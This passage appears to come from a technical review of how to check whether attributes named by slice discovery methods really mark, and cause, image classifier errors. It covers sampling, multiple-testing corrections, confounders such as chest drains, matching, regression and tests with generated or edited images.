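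To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues ranked the test images of broccoli by their CLIP similarity to it, went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They dropped descriptions with fewer than 15 matches, which left 136. A broccoli description counted as right if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli".

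| Source of the set | Descriptions that were right (%) | Pictures fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were right. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The matching pictures came from the same test photographs that the methods had searched. Some may therefore also have been in the slices, which would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

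Descriptions that fitted most of a slice's pictures were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those slices. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

People wrote all of these descriptions, so the 51% doesn't measure how well a captioner or a language model would do. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* tests machine-written descriptions from two versions of Domino for six ImageNet classes. Descriptions that were nonsensical or left out the object, such as "A photo of skiing at sandal", made up 62% of one version's output and 33% of the other's.

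The remaining descriptions made sense but mostly did not identify serious failures. On 50 new web images per description, a strong classifier failed 7 to 9% of the time. It failed on 1.3% of images retrieved with plain prompts such as "a photo of a broom", and on 11.5% of ImageNet's own pictures, where the scoring was stricter. It failed on only 10% of the new images that matched the clear description "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". Descriptions that people had refined with AdaVision while looking at new images had an average failure rate of 28.5%.

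### How a coherent slice misleads

Slice discovery methods look for similar images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 200 of 1,000 giraffes. The giraffe is behind a fence in 300 of the pictures, and the model misses 60 of those, so its error rate is 20% with or without a fence. A method could still find a slice of 20 pictures of giraffes behind fences, 18 of them errors. "A giraffe behind a fence" describes every picture in the slice, but the model does no worse on giraffes behind fences than on other giraffes. The slice has a high error rate because it leaves out 238 of the 240 fence pictures that the model got right.

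This may seem to conflict with Bayes' rule, which for an attribute a can be written as

P(error | a) / P(error) = P(a | error) / P(a)

If an attribute's share of the errors and its share of the class are measured on the same full sample, and its share of the errors is larger, then examples with that attribute must have a higher error rate than the class as a whole. If its share of the errors is twice as large, their error rate is twice as high.

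The giraffe slice doesn't meet that condition because its 20 pictures, which all show a fence, are not a random sample of the errors. Of all 200 errors, 60 show a fence. That is 30%, the same as the share of fences in the class, so with this figure the rule correctly gives no increase.

B2T has a different problem because it compares average CLIP similarity scores instead of counting images. Misclassified giraffes could score higher for "fence" because of bars, netting or branches, even if they are behind fences no more often than correctly classified giraffes. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to such averages, which may be one reason several of B2T's positive-scoring keywords for blond faces did not mark error slices.

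### An audit of one name

Counting the images with the attribute in a fresh sample avoids both problems. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the attribute, the expected direction of the difference, the test and the smallest gap worth reporting. *EvalRx* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for diagnosing models, requires much the same for each claim about a failure.
2. Collect images of the class that played no part in finding the name, without looking at the model's predictions.
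3. Confirm by eye which images have the attribute, with the predictions still hidden and a written rule for doubtful cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
4. Compute the performance gap and its uncertainty.
5. Correct for the number of names tried.

Suppose the name is "forest", and someone checks it on 400 new photographs of waterbirds:

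| Waterbirds | Images | Errors | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a forest | 60 | 25 | 41.7 |
| Elsewhere | 340 | 55 | 16.2 |
| All | 400 | 80 | 20.0 |

Accuracy is 80% for the class and 58.3% in forests, a performance gap of 21.7 points. Forests appear in 15% of all the pictures but 31% of the errors, so by Bayes' rule the error rate in forests is about twice the rate for the class.

The gap is smaller than the 25.5-point difference in error rate between pictures with and without forest, because the forest pictures also count towards the class average. The gap always equals this difference times the share of pictures without the attribute, here 0.85. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance by subgroup, also compares each subgroup with a complementary group in its significance tests.

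The standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀) = √(0.417 × 0.583/60 + 0.162 × 0.838/340) ≈ 0.067

where p₁ and p₀ are the error rates with and without the attribute, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images. This gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 39 points for the difference and 11 to 33 for the performance gap. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 60 forest pictures, so adding more pictures of birds elsewhere would hardly help.

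The classifier almost certainly does worse on waterbirds in forests, but the cause could be something common in forest photos, such as poor light.

### Correcting for fifty names

A permutation test measures how likely chance alone is to produce such a result. It reassigns the 60 "forest" labels at random among the 400 pictures and counts how many errors receive one. The expected count is 12, and the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one (the p-value) is about 0.00002.

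But suppose "forest" was one of 50 names that someone tried on these pictures. An attribute that is unrelated to the errors and present in 60 pictures has a 3% chance of showing a performance gap of ten points or more. With 50 such attributes, independent of each other, the chance that at least one shows a gap that large is 79%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of names. For "forest" this gives about 0.001, still far below the usual limit of 0.05. The interval for the gap also widens to about 3 to 40 points. The gap is therefore still statistically significant, but there is no longer good evidence that it exceeds the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. The count has to include every name that anyone tried on these pictures, even names dropped after a quick look.

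Bonferroni can miss many real findings when the list is long. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and keeps it and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest of 50 p-values are 0.00002, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02, and the others are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the procedure keeps three names, while Bonferroni would keep one.

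Named groups often overlap, since a bird can be in a forest and in poor light. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls false findings when groups overlap, if each outcome is either right or wrong, the sample is large, and certain other conditions hold.

Another option is to screen the names on one set of images and test only the best on another. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show why the second set matters. They examined a language model's answers to 115 questions about long documents and screened 34 yes-or-no properties on 57 of the questions. For twenty of the properties, error rates differed by at least ten points between questions with and without the property. The property that stood out most, a high density of named entities, had a difference of 36 points and a p-value of 0.008, or 0.28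 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On the other 58 questions, the difference for that property was only five points.

The second set can be used for only one test. If a user keeps adding images until the gap looks significant, ordinary p-values will be too small. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for audits in which the auditor chooses what to examine next as results come in.

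### Searching for matching images

A random sample works well for common attributes. But if only 1% of waterbird pictures show snow, finding 60 of them would mean looking through about 6,000, so users usually search with CLIP instead. The images at the top of a search aren't typical of the group. In the COCO study, the model recognised 88% of the 100 pictures closest to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. For giraffes the figures were 98% and 83%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher, although for skis the model did worse on the top pictures (62%) than on all of them (74%).

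They therefore compared one searched sample with another, hoping that the bias would affect both equally. They also tried two alternatives, one of which ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the plain prompt:

| Ranking of matching images | Comparison images | Descriptions that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the description | Top 100 for the plain prompt | 51 |
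| Similarity to the description | Whole class | 37 |
| Description relative to plain prompt | Whole class | 68 |

Domino came first and random errors last under all three, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. In a small trial with five descriptions, the relative ranking returned more images that matched (75% against 48%), but the model was also less accurate on those matches (30% against 47%). Checking each image by hand removes the ones that don't match but can't make the remaining sample representative.

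A search can also miss most of a group. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) describes terms in historical photo collections whose matching images are close to each other in CLIP's embedding space but far from the term, so none of the images appear in the top results. On *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark of rare objects in driving scenes, four models scored between 9% and 10% mean average precision when searching by text. A score of 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one.

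Labelling the whole dataset avoids the search. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) did this with text in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, using a language model to decide whether each text belonged to a named group. They then compared accuracy on the group with overall accuracy. According to the true labels, accuracy was significantly lower on seven of the 26 groups. The method found all seven, with one false alarm, although its own labels had an average F1 of only 0.72. Labelling 6,000 texts cost about $1.70 per group.

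A vision-language model could label images in the same way. A person should then check random samples of both its "yes" and "no" labels, because checking only the "yes" labels would not reveal the images it missed.

### How many images are enough

The number of images with the attribute matters most. If accuracy on the named group is 60%, the approximate 95% interval around it is:

| Images with the attribute | Interval (points) |
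|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 |
| 40 | ±15 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |

The COCO study used 15 to 40 matching images per description, so its verdict on any single description is uncertain. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 70% on the named group and 80% on the comparison sample, a test with 15 images from the group would show a gap of more than 20 points about a fifth of the time. Averages over many descriptions are more reliable.

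A minimum difference for reporting raises the number further. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the total number of images:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

Here δ is the true difference in error rates, c is the smallest observed difference that the user will report, and π is the share of images with the attribute. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. Suppose c is ten points, 15% of the images have the attribute, and the error rate without it is 16%. The user then needs about 450 images if the true difference is 15 points, and about 2,700 if it is 12 points. A true difference of exactly ten points would pass only about half the time, however many images the user collected.

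A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is fine. In simulations with 80 examples for screening and 80 for checking, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 8.7% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points before the procedure confirmed it 80% of the time. A name that fails the check on so few images is still undecided. *GH-ESD* classes "cars occluded severely by trees" this way because too few examples match the description to test it.

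## Why a named attribute can go with errors without causing them

Suppose the name "snow" passes the check on 400 new pictures. The classifier gets 42% of the 100 snowy pictures wrong and 18% of the other 300. Accuracy is 58% in snow and 76% overall, a performance gap of 18 points, and the difference in error rates is more than four times its standard error. It would be natural to conclude that snow confuses the classifier. But the result looks different once the pictures are split by the size of the object:

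| Pictures | Small objects | Large objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 errors in 80 (50%) | 2 errors in 20 (10%) | 42 errors in 100 (42%) |
| No snow | 30 errors in 60 (50%) | 24 errors in 240 (10%) | 54 errors in 300 (18%) |

The classifier misclassifies half of the small objects and a tenth of the large ones, whatever the weather. Snowy pictures have more errors only because 80% of them show small objects, compared with 20% of the other pictures. Size is a confounder because it is associated with both the named attribute, snow, and the errors. Collecting more pictures would make the gap look more certain without removing the confounding.

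If the named attribute has no effect of its own, a confounder produces a difference in error rates of

Δ = (q₁ − q₀) × (e₁ − e₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of pictures with the confounder among those with and without the named attribute, and e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without the confounder. For snow this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points, which is the whole difference. The formula also helps to dismiss rivals. If small objects were only five points more common in snow, size could explain at most five points of the difference, even if the classifier got every small object wrong.

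### Attributes that travel together

One benchmark for face analysis contains portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on its dark-skinned women. But Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that almost none of the light-skinned women in it have short hair, so hair length correlates with skin colour among the women. When they varied one feature at a time in generated faces, they found biases due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not skin colour.

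The second attribute may not be visible. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models that detect findings in chest X-rays. The AUC differed significantly between race groups in 40 models when all hospitals were pooled, but in none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one of these hospitals and most of the Asian patients came from the other, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

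Insurance gave a similar result. The AUC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models when compared within hospitals, but in no models when compared within both hospitals and age bands. Patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the X-rays under Medicare, and for about 30% under Medicaid or private insurance.

Several attributes named for one slice can also go with errors when only one of them causes the errors. For landbirds, the language model in LADDER suggested that the classifier was responding to a bamboo forest, the colour yellow or a bird perching on a tree. A bird pasted in front of bamboo may well look as if it is perching, so bamboo and perching could both show a gap even if only one of them affects the classifier.

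### Hard pictures, wrong labels and crowded scenes

Some attributes appear in pictures that anyone would find hard to classify. Kim and colleagues linked the keyword "street" to misclassified plastic bags and "office" to misclassified notebooks, and suggest that the classifier struggles in complex scenes with many objects. If so, moving the bag to an equally crowded beach would not help. The small drop that Dunlap and colleagues found on pictures with people may be another example.

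Having people or an unrelated classifier label the same pictures can help test whether a shortcut causes the errors. If they make the same mistakes, a shortcut specific to the first classifier is a less likely cause, although two classifiers trained on similar data may share one. People's error rates can also differ between groups. In one study that Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed, the dermatologists' error rates differed significantly between patient groups in all four comparisons.

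Wrong labels can also produce a gap, as with the bees labelled "fly". Kim and colleagues also found wild boars labelled "pig", where the keyword was "boar".

In other pictures, the label and the prediction are both right. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desktop computer. The classifier answered "desktop computer", and the keyword was "desk". Another picture shows custard apples at a market. The classifier answered "grocery store", and the keyword was "market". ImageNet allows one label per picture, so these answers count as errors. Removing the desk from the first picture would do little to change the classifier's answer as long as the computer stayed.

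So it makes sense to check first whether the predicted object is in the picture. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP tends to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. If the picture contains no train, the tracks are a much more plausible cause of the error than the desk was.

### Words that are only close to the cue

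Kim and colleagues also tested a classifier on household objects from countries with different income levels. For misclassified wardrobes, the keyword was "cave". The wardrobes were in dark rooms that resemble caves, so the cause may be darkness, or perhaps the design of the furniture. Collecting pictures of wardrobes in caves would test the wrong attribute.

The top keyword for misclassified landbirds was "seagull", with a score of 3.10. Gulls are waterbirds, so the captioner had probably misidentified landbirds pictured against the sea. The useful information is the water in the background, which the keyword implies but doesn't state.

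Models that name attributes also tend to use familiar words. *Clarify* (2024) introduces a tool in which people describe a classifier's errors in their own words, and compares their descriptions with B2T's keywords. For bighorn sheep, B2T's top keyword was "goat", followed by "sheep". The classifier was right on only one of the 17 images whose captions contained "goat", so the gap is large, but the keyword mostly reflects the captioner's use of an everyday name for an uncommon animal. The researchers' own phrase was "rocky hillside". Across 31 ImageNet classes, their phrase was never B2T's top keyword, and it was in the top ten for only five. Their phrases are hypotheses too, so this mismatch doesn't show that the researchers were right.

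*Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP also has a similar bias, giving higher scores to more common and more concrete words. B2T and VisDiff partly avoid this bias by comparing the same word's scores on two sets of pictures, which cancels any increase that the word gets on all pictures. A method that ranks different words by raw similarity doesn't correct for the bias.

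### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers do better on one sex than the other for some diseases, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. A follow-up study ruled out breast shadows as the reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng et al., 2024) then used slice discovery to look for another explanation for the gap in detecting collapsed lungs.

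Clustering the images by the classifier's representation and comparing the best and worst clusters pointed to the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already identified. The classifier was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. It did worse on patients who had a collapsed lung or a drain but not both.

Drain use also differs by sex. In CheXpert, one of the two datasets, among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the shares were almost equal (50.5% of men and 50.2% of women). A classifier that responds only to drains would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 0.505 − 0.230)/2 = 0.64 for men and (1 + 0.502 − 0.147)/2 = 0.68 for women, although it never uses the patient's sex.

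Olesen and colleagues tested the idea by comparing AUC for men and women in CheXpert twice. With chest drains at their natural frequency in each sex, the AUC differed significantly (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in both, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

This is good evidence that sex is mostly a proxy for something correlated with drains, but weaker evidence that the drain itself is the cue, because equalising drains also tends to equalise whatever comes with them, such as how ill the patients are. The best and worst clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues mention as a possible explanation but didn't test. A p-value above 0.1 doesn't show that the remaining gap is zero, and the ten resamplings are not independent because they come from the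 same collection.

The drain labels are another weak point. Some came from non-experts, one set omits images the labellers disagreed on, and two studies of the same dataset report significantly different shares of patients with drains.

For atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to inflate, the clusters suggested a new shortcut, the wires of heart monitors. Olesen and colleagues labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without the disease, wires appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with the disease, they appeared in 50% from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. The classifier seems to use wires as a sign of disease. But Olesen and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of men and women with wires equally common in both groups, so the link to the sex gap is still a hypothesis.

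Other models may depend less on drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on the representation of MedCLIP, a medical variant of CLIP. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and it showed no notable difference between men and women. This fits Olesen and colleagues' explanation, since a model that relies little on drains should have little of the resulting sex gap. However, it is only one case.

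### Stratifying

Stratifying means grouping pictures by the rival attribute and then comparing, within each group, those with the named attribute to those without it, as in the snow table. It requires labels for the rival attribute but no new pictures.

Holding more attributes fixed soon makes the groups small. The table has only 20 snowy pictures of large objects, with two errors, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and snow might still cause errors on large objects. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, a race difference in AUC had to exceed about 0.07 to count as significant when they held only the hospital fixed, and 0.14 when they also held age and the direction of the X-ray fixed.

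Repeated pictures of the same person can make a chance difference look statistically significant. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every X-ray as independent still found a statistically significant difference in false positives 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients brought this down to 5%.

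Mistakes in the rival attribute's labels leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose the size labels in the snow example are wrong for a random fifth of the pictures. Among pictures labelled "small", the error rates become 48% with snow and 30% without, and among those labelled "large", 30% and 12%. About 18 of the original 24 percentage points remain, so snow again appears to cause errors. This is a risk with automatic labels. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays that a model had labelled as having no drain, three did have one.

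Stratifying can also remove part of a real effect. If snow covers the lower half of an object, it makes the visible part smaller, and comparing only objects of the same visible size would miss the errors this causes.

### Matching

Matching pairs each picture that has the attribute with a similar one that lacks it. In the snow example, 60 snowy pictures of small objects and 20 of large objects can be matched by object size with pictures without snow, and each group has 32 errors. The other 20 snowy pictures have no match, so the result does not cover them.

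Matching can also show what a classifier's correct answers depend on. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. For each test, they chose X-rays without a fracture that resembled the fracture cases in more and more respects:

| Matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
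| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables, including the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is close to chance, so the network had apparently learned to recognise the circumstances of a fracture more than the fracture itself. Part of the drop could come from harder comparisons, since the matched patients without fractures resemble those with them. But a second network, from another research group, stayed at 0.99 after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on for it.

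Matching leaves fewer images to test on. The fully matched test set had 411 images, out of 5,970. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a larger design, with 72 chest X-rays for each of 84 combinations of sex, age band, finding and label. To fill every combination, the researchers had to merge two age bands and drop pneumonia.

They also checked X-ray direction, which they had not matched. The share of X-rays taken from front to back differed by 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and by up to 5.8 between age bands. By the formula above, even if that direction raised the error rate by 20 points, it would account for only about one point of any difference in error rate between age bands. This check is worth doing for every rival attribute that has labels, but neither matching nor stratifying can rule out one that nobody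 recorded.

### Regression with rival attributes

With several rivals, the groups become too small to compare one by one, and a regression can estimate all the effects together. For the snow example, a logistic regression would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · snow + β₂ · small

where p is the probability of an error, and "snow" and "small" are each 1 or 0. With snow alone in the model, the odds of an error are 3.3 times higher in snow. Once size is included, β₁ falls to zero, and small objects have nine times the odds of large ones.

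The regression needs less data because it assumes how the effects combine. In this version, snow multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount for small and large objects. If snow harms only small ones, the model needs an extra term for the combination. The regression also can't separate attributes that always occur together. If every snowy picture showed a small object and no other picture did, "snow" and "small" would fit the data equally well.

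### Comparing with a second model

A developer who can retrain the classifier can also train a second model on data without the correlation and compare the two, as Nam and colleagues did with coloured digits. If "forest" pictures are hard in themselves, the second model should have trouble with them too. If the gap in accuracy disappears, the original training data probably contributed to the errors.

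The two training sets must otherwise be alike, which is hard to arrange. Adding waterbirds on land breaks the correlation but also makes a rare group common, so either change could explain the improvement. Cutting the common pairings to the size of the rare ones avoids this problem but leaves very few images to train on.

Comparing a series of models gives more information than comparing two. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses classifiers trained at ten levels of correlation between a disease and the direction of the X-ray. It reports that edited images can reveal that a classifier relies on the direction when accuracy alone does not, so equal accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on an attribute.

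*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) changes the model instead of the data. It trains networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age, varies how strongly they encode age, and checks whether the performance gaps between age groups change too. A consistent relationship suggests that the networks use age as a shortcut. But making a network encode age more strongly may also make it encode anything correlated with age more strongly.

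It also matters which part of the model changes. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained image encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group, and the median race difference in false positives was 0.096, compared with 0.089 for encoders trained on the natural mix. This suggests that the mix of races in pretraining does not cause the difference. However, they trained the final classifier for every encoder on the same unbalanced data, so that step could still be responsible.

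### How often a named attribute is a cause

There seems to be no general estimate of how often named attributes cause errors. Johnson and colleagues found that 51% of descriptions had a real performance gap, but this is a weaker requirement than causing the errors.

In *Clarify*, researchers named spurious attributes for 31 ImageNet classes, and in 25 of them the classifier also did worse on the affected images in a second test set. The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier relies on each attribute, but a confounder would produce the same result if it went with the attribute in both test sets, as small objects go with snow.

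For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure that could supply such a rate. It first finds features that are associated with too many predictions of a label, then removes each feature from the text and keeps only those whose removal significantly lowers the label's probability. Measuring the share of features kept across many image classifiers and naming methods would answer the question.

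## Generating images to test whether the attribute causes the errors

An intervention test changes only the named attribute, so it can rule out other explanations for the errors, including attributes that nobody has labelled. To test "snow", the user takes photographs without snow, makes a copy of each with snow on the ground, and runs the classifier on both versions. Everything else, such as the object's size and the camera angle, stays the same within each pair, so a consistent change in the predictions must come from the edit.

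Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, can make or edit images in bulk, whereas conceptual counterfactuals change only the network's representation.

### Counting broken and repaired predictions

Suppose a classifier gets 160 of 200 snow-free photographs right. The user makes one set of copies with snow added and, as a control, another with fallen leaves added to the ground. The leaves should not affect the classifier's accuracy.

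| Edit | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Accuracy after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 34 | 10 | 68 |
| Fallen leaves | 11 | 9 | 79 |

The snow edit lowers accuracy by (34 − 10)/200, or 12 percentage points, and the leaves edit lowers it by one point. If object size explained all the errors in snow, as in the earlier example, the snow edit would break about as many predictions as it repaired.

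McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the classifier was right once and wrong once. With b broken and c repaired predictions, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 10)² / 44 ≈ 13.1

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The exact version treats each of the 44 pairs as a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.82 for the split in the leaves test. Treating the original and snowy pictures as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.006 for snow, so pairing makes the evidence much stronger. The 95% interval for the drop is about 6 to 18 points.

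The leaves still changed 20 results, probably because some predictions were so close to the decision boundary that almost any edit could flip them. A user who only counted changes would attribute all 44 to snow, although editing alone might have caused nearly half of them.

The photographs should also be a random sample of the class. If the user starts only from photographs that the classifier gets right, an edit can break predictions but never repair any, and the harmless leaves would seem to lower accuracy by 7 points (11 of 160). Starting only from errors has the opposite effect, and the leaves would seem to repair 9 of 40. Since both edits start from the same photographs, the user can also use McNemar's test to compare the snowy copies with the leafy ones and check whether snow does more harm.

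### Changing the prompt

An easier design generates two separate sets of images, one with the attribute in the prompt and one without. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used it both to find names and to test them:

1. Generate images with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier gets them wrong.
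2. Group similar errors and caption them.
3. Generate new images from each caption and measure the error rate again.
4. Shorten the caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives.

The third step tests each caption on images that played no part in suggesting it. These are results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Error | Added to the prompt | Rate without it (%) | Rate with it (%) |
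|---|---|---|---|
| Fly classified as a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014 | 0.72 |
| Crayfish classified as a chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047 | 1.73 |
| Persian cat classified as a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022 | 0.0032 |

The flower makes the error about 500 times more likely, but the classifier makes it on fewer than 1% of images. Measuring the lowest rate in the table took 9.1 million images. The search also missed a better description of the cat errors. A prompt for a cat walking in the snow gave an error rate of 0.016%, five times the rate for a green background.

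The two sets of images are generated separately, so they may differ in more than the flower. For example, a generator may draw flies on flowers from closer up or with a more blurred background. The result therefore shows that the prompt with the flower leads to more errors, but not that the flower itself causes them.

Generated images can give a misleading result if they also differ from the dataset in some other way. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. Most plates in ImageNet have food on them, but nearly all the generated plates were empty, so the grass alone may not explain the errors.

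The solution was textual inversion, which keeps the generator fixed and uses each class's training images to learn a new "word" for how that class looks in the dataset. A prompt can then combine the learned word for "plate" with "in the grass". With these prompts, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%. With prompts for empty plates instead, it fell to 6%, so emptiness explained most of the original failure.

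The same method produced a benchmark of 23 changes to images, such as different backgrounds, weather, lighting and styles. Placing objects in water and showing them in studio lighting lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. However, classifiers with better ordinary accuracy showed much larger gains on the water images than on the studio-lit ones.

### Searching combinations of attributes

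Testing one attribute at a time can miss errors that occur only when several attributes are combined. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They generated 16 images for each of the 1,230 combinations they tested, which they chose to include every possible set of values for any three attributes.

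The prompt that produced the most confusion with snowploughs was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". One classifier, a ViT-B/16, labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs, although changing any one of these attributes alone did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plough.

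Unlike Domino and B2T, this search needs no images of the rare group, but it covers only the attributes and values that a person lists. Even if it covers every set of three attributes, it can miss an error that needs four or five.

### Editing a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the paired test because it starts from real photographs. It captions each photograph and has a language model change one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping the rest as close to the original as possible.

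They tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes known for strong spurious cues. As controls, they passed the photographs through the generator without an edit and made edits from captions with a random word changed. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Original | Regenerated without an edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
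| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed when the generator redrew the photographs without editing them, so the traces it ordinarily leaves do not explain the classifiers' errors. But redrawing changes the images much less than editing does. On a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from the originals, the redrawn photographs scored 13.6, the random edits 51.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. The random edits are therefore the fairer comparison, and LANCE's edits lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points more than they did.

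Edits to the background had the largest effect. Replacing huskies with schnauzers in pictures of dog sleds made ResNet-50 misclassify the images, presumably because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training data. Prabhu and colleagues measured the effect of each type of edit by the absolute change in the classifier's confidence. This measure doesn't distinguish edits that help the classifier from edits that harm it, so it would be more informative to count separately the predictions that became wrong and those that became right.

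Some attributes can be tested without an image generator. A watermark, for example, is easy to paste onto any photograph without changing the rest. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) changes an image's pixels to push a classifier towards a chosen class. Pushing towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, repeatedly produced text-like shapes, which pointed to a watermark in the training images. The researchers then measured the watermark's effect on accuracy and found that it led to more images being wrongly classified as Granny Smiths.

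### Agents that design their own tests

In all these systems, people fix the sequence of steps in advance. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, in which a vision-language model chooses the experiments. MAIA can retrieve the real images that most strongly activate part of a network, generate new images, edit them and summarise the results. It forms a hypothesis, writes a short program to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the scores. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and has it conclude after 25 rounds.

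An agent like this can stop too early, at the first explanation that seems to fit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent with a check to prevent this. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for images with and without the attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for what its explanation missed and starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear.

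Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird isn't on a beach. When the dependency was strong, a language model preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three simpler methods, including a MAIA-style agent, about 60% of the time. This is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie. SAIA's descriptions also better predicted the tested models' scores on generated images, but SAIA checks its own descriptions by almost the same measure.

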